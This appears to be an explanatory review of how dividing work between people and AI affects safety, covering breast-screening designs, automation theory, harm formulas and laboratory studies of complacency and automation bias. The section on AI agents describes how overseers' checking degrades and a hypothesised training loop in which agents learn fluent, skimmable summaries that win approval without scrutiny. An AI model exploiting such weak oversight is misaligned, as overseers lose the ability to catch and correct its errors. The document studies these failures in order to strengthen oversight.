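# How the Division of Work Between People and AI Affects Safety

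## What it means to divide work between people and AI

Function allocation means deciding which tasks in a system go to people and which go to machines. Psychologists and engineers have worked on it since the mid-twentieth century, first for aircraft and air traffic control and later for industrial plants. Organisations face the same decision when they bring in artificial intelligence (AI). An AI system usually takes over some of the tasks in a job and leaves the rest to people. People also get new tasks, such as approving what the AI system proposes or taking over when it fails, and safety then depends partly on whether anyone can do those tasks well.

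### One job, five divisions

In breast screening programmes, radiologists check X-ray images (mammograms) of women without symptoms for signs of cancer. If an image looks suspicious, the programme recalls the woman for more tests. In most organised European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. Cases on which they disagree, or which both find suspicious, usually go to a consensus or arbitration process, as *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* describes for Norway. The second reading finds more cancers but doubles the work, and radiologists are scarce, so many groups have tried giving part of the job to AI. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviewed thirteen such studies, most of them simulations on past images, covering about a million examinations in total.

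AI has the smallest role when it only advises the person doing the work. Radiologists in Córdoba, Spain, and at three American academic sites could see the AI software's marks and risk scores while they read each image, but they made every decision themselves.

In a second division the AI replaces one of the two readers. England began a trial of AI-aided screening in November 2026 that will involve nearly 700,000 women, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Yesil (2026), in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*, describes it as a test of whether software can replace the second human reader. The effect of this division depends heavily on what happens when the AI and the remaining radiologist disagree. Most studies in the review sent such cases to another radiologist. A simulation on images from Munich instead recalled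 every woman whom either the AI or the radiologist flagged, and recalls rose from 13% to as much as 25%. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* describes a more cautious variant, in which the AI counts as second reader only when it agrees with the first radiologist that no recall is needed, and a second radiologist reads all other cases.

The AI can also sort cases so that people concentrate on the risky ones. In MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, with the software's marks visible only at 8 and 9, and two radiologists read those scoring 10. Every image had at least one human reader. Other designs let the software clear the lowest-scoring examinations without a human reader. In a simulation on images from Malmö, the researchers set the threshold so that the software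 would clear about half of all examinations this way. Across the designs of this kind in the review, 20% to 70% of examinations skipped human reading.

In a fourth division, the AI decides while a person monitors. None of the thirteen studies ran a whole programme this way, but MASAI applied the idea to a small group by recalling women whose AI risk scores were in the top 1% unless the radiologist saw an obvious false positive.

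Finally, the AI can decide alone. Four of the reviewed papers measured how well software would perform without a human reader. Sossavi and colleagues left those results out of their pooled figures because no clinic works that way. But the AI would in effect have decided alone for the women whose images the Malmö software would have cleared.

| Division | Who settles the case | When a person could catch a cancer the AI missed |
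|---|---|---|
| AI advises a reader | Radiologist | Always, since a radiologist reads every image |
| AI replaces one of two readers | AI and radiologist if they agree, usually another radiologist if not | Always, but one radiologist has to spot it first |
| AI sorts the cases | Radiologists, except for images the AI clears | At the reading, or never for cleared images |
| AI decides, a person monitors | AI, unless the monitor steps in | Only if the monitor examines that image |
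| AI decides alone | AI | Only in a later audit |

### Tasks, roles and authority

A task is a piece of work with its own result, such as judging whether an image looks suspicious. A role is a set of tasks together with the information, responsibility and authority (the right to settle the outcome) that go with them. The same task can belong to very different roles. For example, a radiologist in Córdoba and a radiologist handling one of MASAI's top-risk cases both look at an image that software has scored. The Córdoba radiologist has to reach a verdict, while the MASAI radiologist has to find grounds for stopping a recall that will otherwise go ahead.

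Guidance for the European Society of Breast Imaging by Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, treats AI as an optional aid whose findings a radiologist may overrule without giving reasons in the report. The name of a design can obscure who has this authority. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* calls a design in which AI replaces one radiologist "AI-companion", and describes the AI as a supportive tool that leaves decisions to humans. Yet when the AI's result matches the first radiologist's, no second radiologist looks at the image. It is safer to judge a design by who decides each kind of case than by its name.

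Human oversight is a role in which a person checks an AI system's work and can correct or stop it. Without the power to intervene, the person can only watch errors happen, but that power is of little use if the person lacks the information to spot them.

Mammography software returns marks and a score, while an AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks. In a clinic, an agent might fetch a woman's earlier images, draft the report and book the follow-up appointment. Overseeing the agent means checking a series of actions, some of which may already have had effects by the time anyone looks.

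### The classic schemes

The oldest scheme comes from *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (1951), a study of American air traffic control in which Fitts, Henneman and colleagues asked what people should do in a system not yet built. They outlined four options, ranging from full automation with no operators to human control with better displays, and then compared the abilities of people and machines. They judged that people were better at detecting faint light and sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long-term memory, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly and forcefully, doing routine work, storing information briefly, deducing and computing, and doing many things at once.

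This became known as the Fitts list. It is also called HABA-MABA, for "humans are better at, machines are better at" (Baber, Waterson and colleagues, 2024, *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function*). Read literally, it implies that designers should give each function to whichever side does it better, a rule that later drew heavy criticism. Fitts and colleagues were more careful, writing that nobody could foresee what machines might do in future. Mammography software, for example, now perceives patterns, a function they gave to people. They also thought people made poor monitors and preferred to have machines monitor people, for instance with equipment that would prevent a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space.

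The Fitts list helps with the question of who should do a task. It has little to offer on tasks that a person and a machine do together, and for those Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, drew up a scale. They were studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles with mechanical arms. Their ten levels run roughly as follows:

1. The person does everything up to handing the computer an instruction to carry out.
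2. The computer works out the options.
3. The computer also suggests an option, which the person may ignore.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not do it.
5. The computer carries out its selected action if the person approves.
6. The computer carries out its selected action unless the person stops it in time.
7. The computer does the whole job and always informs the person afterwards.
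8. The computer does the whole job and informs the person only on request.
9. The computer does the whole job and determines whether to inform the person.
10. The computer also determines whether to do the job at all.

A level of automation is how much of a task the machine does before a person must act. The step from level 5 to level 6 is a large one for oversight, because an inattentive person delays the action at level 5 but does not stop it at level 6. MASAI's rule for top-risk women sits near level 6, but its default is a recall, so a radiologist's inattention puts a healthy woman through needless tests and does not cause a missed cancer. The same level with "no recall" as the default would be much more dangerous.

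A single number also doesn't show which part of the work the machine does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore split work into four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Advisory mammography software does much of the analysis, very little of the choosing and none of the acting. The scheme is meant for designers, who pick a level for each stage and ask first how it will affect the operator's workload, awareness of the situation, vigilance and skills, and then how reliable the automation is and how serious its mistakes would be.

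Designers using these schemes usually fix the division of work in advance, but with AI agents it may shift during the work. Baber and colleagues explored this with four simulated agents in a maze, where some agents collected tokens that acted as traps for others. They propose that team members continually update trust scores for one another, based on capability, predictability and integrity (roughly, whether a teammate keeps to the team's goals and limits). A task might then go to the second most capable agent because the others trust the most capable one too little.

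### How the human part can fail

Dividing work between people and AI can lead to failures such as automation bias and complacency. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. For example, a radiologist might notice a shadow but dismiss it because the software did not mark it. Complacency is checking a machine less because it has usually been right. The two overlap, but a complacent radiologist may never look closely enough to notice the shadow.

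People who only monitor a process lose track of its state and are slow or wrong when they take over, which is known as the out-of-the-loop problem. As early as 1951, Fitts and colleagues argued that an air traffic controller cannot decide well in an emergency without having followed the traffic just before it. A design standard from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, requires designers to give users an active part in the work at any level of automation, on the grounds that passive users do not stay aware of what the system is doing.

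Deskilling is the gradual loss of a person's ability to do a task after a machine has done it for some time. For example, a pilot who relies on the autopilot gets worse at flying by hand. Diffusion of responsibility occurs in groups, when each member does less about a problem because others could also act. Two readers who each count on the other to be thorough may catch fewer errors than two who don't.

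### Harm and its stand-ins

A safety outcome is a harm, such as a death, an injury or a cancer that spread because nobody acted on it. Harm is often rare or slow to appear, so researchers measure proxies that they expect to correlate with it, such as accuracy, reaction time and users' trust. In cancer screening, the usual proxies are the detection rate (cancers found per thousand women), the recall rate and the radiologists' workload. A higher detection rate saves lives only if earlier treatment changes the course of the extra cancers, and some cancers would never have caused harm. Interval cancers, which are found between screenings, are a closer measure of harm because they include cancers missed at the earlier screening. In 2025, Schiaffino and colleagues still found no evidence that AI improved long-term clinical outcomes, which was their reason for letting radiologists overrule it.

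Trust is a weaker stand-in than any of these. People can come to trust a system more while it harms them more.

Two measures help to connect checking with harm. The catch rate is the share of an AI system's harmful errors that a checker notices and stops. The residual harm rate is the share of cases that still end in harm after all checks. If *e* is the share of cases in which the AI makes a harmful error, *c* the catch rate, and *a* the share in which the checker adds harm by overruling something correct, then

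residual harm rate = *e* × (1 − *c*) + *a*.

In a hypothetical example where *a* is zero, an AI system makes 20 harmful errors in 1,000 cases. A checker catches 80% of them, so four people come to harm. A better system makes only five such errors, but its good record makes the checker complacent and the catch rate falls to 20%, so four people still come to harm. Seeing that the harm hasn't changed requires knowing both the AI's accuracy and the catch rate.

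Some kinds of evidence come closer to that last figure than others. Crash and injury records from deployed systems count harm, but they often don't show who was doing what at the time. Accident investigations reconstruct the roles in detail, but they don't cover days without accidents, so they can't be used to calculate a rate. Clinical trials of AI mostly measure detections, recalls and reading time. Laboratory experiments count missed failures, slow takeovers and wrong advice followed, usually with nothing at stake for the participants. Experiments on teams of AI agents count failed tasks or unsafe actions in test settings. Surveys record what people believe and what they report about their own work.

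### Changing the model, and borrowing from older machines

A model-level approach tries to make AI safer by changing or inspecting the model. For example, alignment training adjusts how the model behaves, and interpretability studies its internal workings. This approach mainly affects the AI's own error rate, *e* in the formula above, whereas function allocation mainly affects which errors people can catch and which can reach anyone.

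Much of the evidence on function allocation comes from aviation and process control, the running of plants such as refineries and power stations. In both, machines took over much of the routine control while people stayed on to supervise and to deal with whatever went wrong. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discussed how automating a plant can enlarge the problems with its human operators. This evidence is relevant to AI because someone who watches a screen on which almost nothing goes wrong is likely to stop paying attention, whether an autopilot or a language model is behind it. But older automation did a narrow job in a predictable way, and a trained operator generally knew what correct operation looked like. An AI agent can take on tasks that its designers never listed, and it writes its own justifications, which may persuade a checker without being true. It can also exceed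 its checker's skill, so that even a fully alert person cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. Findings about attention and lost practice should therefore carry over to AI fairly well, but the old remedies of keeping operators alert and well trained may achieve less when the checker cannot judge the work.

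## Why the division of work should affect safety

Several theories of work imply that a checker's catch rate depends heavily on the checker's job, including how often the machine errs and what the checker does the rest of the time. If so, making an AI system more accurate changes the catch rate as well as the error rate, so total harm can go up or down.

### The tasks that automation leaves behind

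Bainbridge began with designers who see human operators as unreliable and try to remove them from the system by automating whatever they can. Operators keep the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, whether or not those tasks suit a person or fit together. In a process plant, that usually meant watching the automatic controls and taking over when they failed.

Operators need practice to take over from automation, but the automation has ended that practice. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while novices overshoot and make the output swing around its target. An operator who has only monitored for a long time may be a novice again. They also have to take over when something is already wrong, and they can't easily tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. Their knowledge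 of the plant fades too, since people best remember what they use. Many of the operators monitoring plants in the early 1980s had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge reported a worry that automated plants depended on skills that later operators would never acquire.

Even a well-practised operator needs time to catch up on what a process is doing. Under manual control, operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for it, but someone who has to act on a sudden alarm doesn't have that time.

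Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments, which Bainbridge cited, suggest that even highly motivated people cannot monitor a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. An alarm can take over the watching, but someone then has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a written log helps little, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in. The problem is more serious when a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, since the operator then has no standard by which to judge those decisions. Bainbridge called monitoring such a computer "an impossible task".

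The theory predicts that operators will be worse at stepping in the less often a system needs them to. Bainbridge therefore thought that the most successful automation might need the most spending on training, with operators either controlling the plant manually for part of every shift or practising on simulators. But she thought a plant should shut down automatically if it can do so simply and cheaply, and that failures that develop within seconds need an automatic response because no person could take over fast enough. The paper supports these claims with scattered studies and gives no failure rates, so it predicts the direction of the effect but not its size.

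Bainbridge pointed out that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to use their own judgment when the instructions don't cover a situation. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) use "irony" to mean a solution that makes its problem bigger, and they extend the idea to the standard remedies of human factors engineering, including training and procedures.

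*Augmented Cognition Requires a Psychologically Sound Human Role* (Zinsli, Kalt and colleagues, 2026) points out that a weak language model invents facts that are easy to spot, while a strong one invents plausible ones. A checker could therefore catch a smaller share of errors even while staying as alert and skilled as ever. The paper gives no measurements to support this argument, but it seems at least partly right, because developers tend to fix the errors that people notice.

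A comparison of what people and machines do well shows none of this. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) argued that methods such as the Fitts list assume a machine can take over one task and leave the rest of the job unchanged. In their view, automation changes how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. A radiologist who starts using mammography software, for example, has to learn when to believe its marks, a task that didn't exist before. Separate tests of the radiologist and the software therefore won't show how well they perform together, so the catch rate has to be measured with the radiologist using the software. Dekker and Woods would ask how to make people and automation "get along together" instead of who does what.

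Zinsli and colleagues turn this into a design procedure. A team studies how people actually do the work, proposes functions for the AI, and considers how each would change the human role. The team designs the screens only once that role is workable, on the grounds that a good interface can't make up for an unworkable role. Their invented example is a heating company that prepares quotations. If AI analyses the building data and writes the system requirements, staff lose the background knowledge they need to check those requirements, so the team leaves that analysis to people. For the later planning step, staff propose systems and the AI lists evidence for and against each, so staff keep using what they know. The procedure is plausible, but an invented example can't show that it reduces errors.

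### What a split job loses

Work can also become less safe when people can't see one another's tasks, an idea that goes back to a 1951 paper on British coal mining by the social scientist Eric Trist and the former miner Ken Bamforth. *Sociotechnical Systems*, Talking About Organizations' guide to the paper, describes how mechanised "longwall" mining replaced small teams that dug coal by hand and did the whole job themselves. The new method spread workers over long distances and three shifts, each with its own part of the job, so no person or team could see the whole. Mining became more efficient, but the miners fought and blamed one another more, and the mines added layers of management because managers couldn't see the whole operation either.

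Splitting work into single tasks probably makes it less safe by reducing mutual checking. A miner who will work under a roof tomorrow has good reason to check the props his teammate set today, and if he has set props himself, he knows what a bad one looks like. A miner who does only one task, on a different shift, has less reason to check the props, may not recognise a bad one, and can blame the previous shift.

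Bamforth later returned to the Yorkshire colliery where he had worked and found miners organising their work differently in a new seam. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, recalls groups that took responsibility for the entire mining cycle, swapped roles and shifts among themselves and needed little supervision. Absenteeism was low, accidents were infrequent and productivity was high, unlike in the conventional parts of the same pit. Trist and his colleagues at the Tavistock Institute built sociotechnical theory on such cases. Its central claim is that organisations should design equipment and social arrangements together, with the group and its whole task as the basic unit. Members learn several skills, so they can cover for one another when something unexpected happens.

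Trist's account of the seam is weak evidence about accidents because it gives no accident counts, and the miners could work this way only because roof control had improved, which may itself have prevented accidents. The mechanism still gives a usable prediction for AI. A nurse who takes a patient's history, orders the tests and follows up on the results would probably notice if a result never arrived. If an AI agent takes over the ordering and follow-up, nobody who has met the patient is waiting for that result any more, and an error in the handoff between the nurse and the agent can go unnoticed even if the nurse does her remaining task perfectly.

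Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, generalised this point in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She argues that safety is a property of a whole system and that an accident can happen even when every component meets its specification. One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which probably crashed in 1999 because its landing legs jolted their sensors as they unfolded, and the software treated the signal as touchdown and shut off the engines too early. The sensors behaved normally and the software followed its instructions, but nobody had made sure that they would work together.

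Leveson treats both people and software as controllers. Each controller acts on a model of the process it controls and needs feedback to keep that model accurate. Accidents follow when the model no longer matches the process, for instance because the feedback goes to someone without the authority to act on it. Her theory predicts that making one component more reliable may not improve safety if the accidents come from the connections between components. It also shows a limit of any calculation based on error rates, since in the nurse's case it's possible that neither she nor the agent made an identifiable error.

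### The same argument for AI agents

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's theory to people who supervise AI agents, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer."

Monitoring was a plant operator's job, but the user of a coding agent wants the code and supervises the agent as a secondary task. To supervise it properly, the user has to judge each proposed step, keep the agent's whole plan in mind and foresee side effects, while the agent produces text faster than anyone can review it. Agents also ask for approval so often that users stop paying attention to what they approve, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. Experienced developers rely on shortcuts, such as trusting the agent to do what its plan describes or assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts usually work, but they miss the errors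 that the plan and the tests don't reveal, which are the ones that most need a person to catch them.

According to the theory, over months users also lose the skills they would need to do better, but the evidence for this part is thinner. Mitchell and colleagues cite developers' own reports and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. This evidence falls far short of showing that a developer would miss a dangerous command.

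Mitchell and colleagues describe a potential feedback loop through training. Companies often train AI systems on human feedback and may judge agents partly by whether users approve. If a tired user approves a fluent explanation without checking it, that approval still counts as a success in training. The agent could then learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would lead users to check even less. Nobody has yet measured this loop in deployed agents.

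Overseers can end up catching a smaller share of an agent's errors even if they stay as careful as before. Suppose an agent makes 100 harmful errors and its overseers catch 80. Training on their feedback removes 60 of the errors they can catch and none of the 20 they can't. The agent now makes 40 errors and the overseers catch 20, so the catch rate has dropped from 80% to 50%. The agent looks much better, but the 20 errors that overseers can't catch still do harm.

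Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies, most of which change the overseer's role. Users could write down their own view before seeing the agent's. The agent could ask for approval only where a decision needs human judgement, and software could check the rest. Overseers could regularly do the underlying work without AI, take breaks and rotate between tasks. An organisation could also assign approval to someone who doesn't benefit from the output. Breaks, rotation and separate approvers don't rely on overseers noticing their own tiredness.

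One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search result waits for the user to evaluate it, whereas an agent acts. This shows that agents are harder to oversee, but people might still learn to do it. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They answer that users rarely read explanations closely, and that an explanation can be wrong or lead users to settle on an opinion too early. A third objection is that alignment training will make errors so rare that oversight hardly matters. Mitchell and colleagues respond that nobody has demonstrated this and that tired raters will corrupt the training. But a lower error rate helps no matter how tired the overseer is, and it makes up for a lower catch rate if fewer errors get through in total.

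### When a more accurate AI does more harm

The simple formula for residual harm put everything a checker spoils into one term, *a*. It is more useful to let *f* be the share of the AI's correct decisions that the checker overrules with harmful results. With *e* for the AI's error rate and *c* for the catch rate, as before,

residual harm rate = *e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *f*.

In an invented case with *f* at zero, an AI system errs in 2% of cases and a checker catches 90% of the errors, which leaves harm in 0.2% of cases. The organisation then buys a better system that errs in only 0.5% of cases, but the checker has grown complacent and catches only 40% of the errors. Harm now occurs in 0.3% of cases, 50% more than before. The new system reduces harm only if the checker catches more than 60% of its errors. At exactly 60%, the checker misses 40% of them, and harm occurs in 0.5% × 40% =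 0.2% of cases, the same as with the old system.

When errors become four times rarer, harm falls only if the share that the checker misses grows less than fourfold. Here it grew sixfold, from 10% to 60%. This rule also limits Bainbridge's argument, because if the original checker had caught less than 75% of errors, the new system would have done less harm even with no checker. A better AI can therefore increase harm only where the old checking was good, which may be true of an experienced control-room crew but is doubtful for a user who clicks through approval requests.

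Adding a second checker can let more errors through if each checker relies on the other. Suppose each of two checkers catches 80% of errors. If they work independently, together they miss 20% × 20%, or 4%. If the second relies on the first and catches only 40% of what is left, they miss 20% × 60%, or 12%. If the first also relaxes because a colleague will look later, and catches only 60%, they miss 40% × 60%, or 24%, which is more than the 20% that one careful checker would miss alone. This diffusion of responsibility may occur among AI agents as well as people. Two checkers can also miss the same errors even if neither relaxes, because the errors that get past the first are the hardest to see.

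Sorting changes the calculation again because no person sees some of the cases. Suppose the AI alone decides a share *q* of cases and errs in *e*₁ of them, while it would err in *e*₂ of the cases that go to a person. Then

residual harm rate = *q* × *e*₁ + (1 − *q*) × [*e*₂ × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*₂) × *f*].

In the earlier example, the AI errs in 2% of cases and a checker catches 90% of the errors, so harm occurs in 0.2% of all cases. If the AI instead clears half the cases alone and its errors are spread evenly, harm rises to 1.1%. If its scores separate easy cases from doubtful ones well, it might err in 0.1% of the cases it clears and 3.9% of the others, and harm comes to about 0.25%. Checkers with half the workload might then catch 95% of the errors in the cases they review, which would reduce harm to about 0.15%, less than when they checked everything. The safety of this design depends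 on how well the scores separate the cases and on whether the organisation lets people spend the saved time on the doubtful ones.

### Why rare errors slip through

Signal detection theory helps explain why a checker's catch rate falls as an AI improves. The checker forms an impression of how suspicious each case looks. Errors look more suspicious than correct decisions on average, but the two groups overlap, so the checker needs a cut-off above which to overrule the AI. The checker's sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. For a given sensitivity, a checker with a lower cut-off catches more errors but also overrules more correct decisions.

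The best cut-off depends on how common errors are. If *P* is the share of cases that are errors, the checker should step in only when the impression is at least β times as likely to come from an error as from a correct decision, where

β = (1 − *P*)/*P* × *V*.

*V* is the checker's loss from overruling a correct decision divided by their loss from missing an error. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) applies this theory to a weapon system that has to tell targets from harmless objects. If targets make up 20% of the objects and *V* is two-thirds, β is about 2.7. When the signals are an AI's errors, β rises steeply as the errors become rarer. The table keeps *V* at two-thirds and assumes a very capable checker, with a sensitivity of 3 and normally distributed impressions.

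| AI's error rate | β | Errors the checker catches | Correct decisions the checker overrules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.7 | 88% | 3.4% |
| 2% | 33 | 63% | 0.4% |
| 0.5% | 133 | 45% | 0.09% |

The checker's ability is the same throughout the table, but they catch fewer errors at the bottom because, when almost every case is correct, a mildly suspicious one is probably correct too. A checker who thinks misses are far worse than needless interventions would start from a lower β, but β would still roughly quadruple when errors became four times rarer.

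Yet this effect is too small to outweigh the AI's improvement. When the AI's error rate falls from 2% to 0.5%, the share of errors the checker misses rises from 37% to 55%, but it would have to rise more than fourfold for more errors to get through. A checker who only adjusts the cut-off sensibly therefore cancels just part of the improvement. For harm to rise, the checker must also become worse at telling errors from correct decisions, or stop looking. Lost practice and wandering attention would cause this, as would the subtler errors that Zinsli and colleagues describe.

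The same reasoning applies to planted errors. Mitchell and colleagues suggest hiding known errors in an agent's output and giving overseers who miss them a break or more training. Bainbridge had rejected artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the computer. Suppose an organisation plants enough errors to raise the error rate the checker sees from 0.5% to 2%. In 100,000 real cases, the checker in the table would catch about 90 more of the AI's 500 errors but would also overrule about 300 more correct decisions. That is worthwhile only if a missed error does several times as much harm as a needless override. A few planted errors would still help an organisation measure the catch rate, which is otherwise hard to learn because nobody reports the errors that everyone missed.

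### How much the person really decides

A checker may have full authority and still have almost no influence on what happens. Douer and Meyer measure that influence with entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. Their responsibility measure is the share of the uncertainty about the final action that remains once the machine's output is known:

responsibility = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*),

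where *Z* is the final action, *Y* is the machine's output and *H* is entropy. The result is 0 if the machine's output always settles the action, and 1 if the action has nothing to do with it. Say a machine recommends acting in half of all cases. A person who goes along with 90% of its recommendations of each kind has a responsibility of 47%. At 99% agreement, it falls to 8%.

In the weapon model, the person could overrule the machine every time, but a rational person's share still fell below 20% once the machine was more than twice as sensitive as they were, and close to zero once it was more than three times as sensitive. When the two were equally sensitive, the person's share was 40% to 60% if both were good at the task and 60% to 80% if both were poor, since a poor machine gives the person little reason to change their mind. With a machine three times as sensitive, the person's share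 rose to 40–50% if their cut-off differed from the machine's by more than a factor of ten, because its recommendations then reflected values different from their own.

Douer and Meyer conclude that a rule requiring a human in the loop can mislead, because it doesn't ensure that the human changes anything. But their model gives the same responsibility to a person whose approval the system awaits and a person who has to stop the system in time. It does so because it leaves out time and assumes a rational person who attends to every case. The two designs are very different for an inattentive person, because only the second system acts without a response.

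The measure also counts good and bad influence alike. Someone who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would get the maximum score of 1. A score near zero is therefore a useful warning that an oversight role may be nominal, but a high score doesn't prove that the role improves safety.

### When removing the checker lowers harm

There may be no reason to have a person present if the best they can do is agree with the machine. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) describes such a case in an Israeli cheese factory. Sensors in 30 milk tanks signal to the control room when a tank is empty, and the operator then presses a button that flushes it with detergent. About once a month, one of the sensors short-circuits and signals that a full tank is empty, so pressing the button ruins the milk.

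An alert that a tank is empty is right 99.975% of the time. Operators estimated that they could tell from memory whether a tank was empty about 90% of the time. If an operator doubts an alert, there is still a 99.8% chance that the tank is empty. Climbing up to look costs about 750 shekels in lost production if the alert was right, while flushing a full tank costs about 5,040. For a doubted alert, the expected cost is about 748 shekels for checking and 11 for pressing the button without checking. The operator should always press it, so their measured responsibility is zero.

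People at the factory saw it differently. Douer and colleagues described a costly false alert to five of them, each with a different job. The control-room operator thought the operator in the story had acted mostly correctly and bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor, two managers and a production worker thought the operator had acted wrongly and held them largely or fully responsible. One reason an organisation might keep a useless checker is that it gives everyone else somebody to blame. The case illustrates this, though five people are too few to show how common such judgements are.

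In general, a checker reduces harm only while *e* × *c*, the errors they catch, exceeds (1 − *e*) × *f*, the correct decisions they spoil. With an error rate of 0.5% and a catch rate of 40%, the checker does net harm if they wrongly overrule more than about one correct decision in 500. If the AI's error rate falls to 0.05%, the limit becomes one in 5,000. If a wrongful override does less damage than a missed error, as a needless recall does compared with a missed cancer, the checker can wrongly overrule more decisions before doing net harm.

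A rational checker would intervene less as the AI improved, and so would never cross that line. But Douer and Meyer warn that real people who can contribute little may lose motivation or interfere more than necessary. Bainbridge mentions a study in which a computer aid made overall performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

The case for removing the checker depends on knowing the AI's error rate under the conditions it will face. The factory had a simple fault with a known frequency and a modest cost. Climbing up to look at doubted alerts would pay off only if flushing a full tank cost more than about 333,000 shekels. For an AI agent, the error rate usually comes from tests that can't cover every task it will be given, and some of its errors may be irreversible. A figure like the 0.05% in the factory calculation could then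 be wrong by a factor of ten without anyone knowing, and a checker who seems useless according to the calculation might be the only person who would notice.

A check can also continue without a person doing it. In the story that Douer and colleagues told the factory staff, the shift manager had filled the tank about half an hour before the alert, and a tank normally lasts about four hours. A rule that blocked flushing soon after a refill would have saved the milk. It would use the same information as the operator's hunch, but it wouldn't depend on how tired the operator was or who was in the control room.

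## Laboratory experiments on people monitoring automation

Laboratory experiments can test whether a checker's catch rate depends on the checker's job. Researchers give volunteers a simulated cockpit or control room, vary how much of the work is automated, and make the machine fail. They know when each failure happened, so they can count how many people noticed it, which is rarely possible in a workplace.

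### Missing failures and following bad advice

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiments on complacency. Forty people worked at a computer flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. Most of them had three tasks at once: keeping a moving target centred with a joystick, keeping fuel tanks at the right level, and supervising an automated system that monitored four gauges and corrected any that drifted. When the system failed to correct a drifting gauge, the person had to notice and press a key.

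*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment with 24 adults aged 19 to 43. Sixteen gauge faults occurred every ten minutes, and each lasted ten seconds if nobody dealt with it. For some participants the automation always caught the same number of faults, either 14 or 9 of the 16, while for the others it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. The alternating group soon caught more than 80% of the faults that the automation missed, while the constant group's detection rate stayed low. The automation missed the same number of faults on average in both groups, so the difference came from how predictable it was.

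Participants whose automation always missed seven faults did no better than those whose automation always missed two, although signal detection theory predicts that people who see more failures catch a larger share of them. The groups were small, so a moderate difference could have gone undetected, but consistent performance seems to have made people relax even when it was consistently poor. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, participants whose automation had been consistent improved but never reached the level of those whose automation had varied.

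Participants who only had to monitor the gauges detected failures very well, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. The failures were therefore noticeable, and participants who also had two other tasks missed them because they were attending to those tasks. People who supervise an AI agent while doing other work may miss its failures for the same reason.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured automation bias as well as missed failures. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, appears to describe the same experiment in full. Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights containing 100 events that called for a button press, such as a gauge entering its red zone. All of them had gauges and a map, and half also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended a response. The researchers told the students with the aid that it could be wrong but that the gauges and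 map were always right.

The aid failed to flag six events and gave wrong instructions for six others. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to flag, while students without one missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong instructions. Overall, they caught 47% of the aid's twelve failures.

On average, the students underestimated the aid, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when it was right about 94% of the time. But students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility made more mistakes of both kinds. This is only a correlation, though it fits the idea that people share responsibility with a machine much as they do with a colleague.

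The aid still improved the total score, from 84 correct responses to 89. People gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the 12 failures. The aid would do net harm if a mistake during a failure were about twice as serious as an ordinary mistake. If the aid failed on only one event in 100 and people behaved the same way, a mistake during a failure would have to be about 24 times as serious for the aid to do net harm. People would probably check a more reliable aid less, but a high rate of missed failures still doesn't by itself prove that a machine is harmful.

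Professional pilots also obeyed a false warning in a more realistic simulator, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). They flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400, and during the flight the warning system falsely indicated an engine fire. The researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of fire that they could check, but nearly all of them shut down an engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine running. What overseers say they would do about a doubtful warning therefore seems to be a poor guide to what they will do.

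### Taking over when the machine stops

When automation fails, someone has to take over the work. Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested this with a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that applies stored rules, gave people different amounts of help. After the expert system failed, people who had relied on more automation took longer to make decisions. They also had less situation awareness, which is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Endsley and Kiris attributed this loss to people passively receiving answers instead of actively working them out. People with more control over the decisions lost less awareness, which suggested that a middle level of automation might be best.

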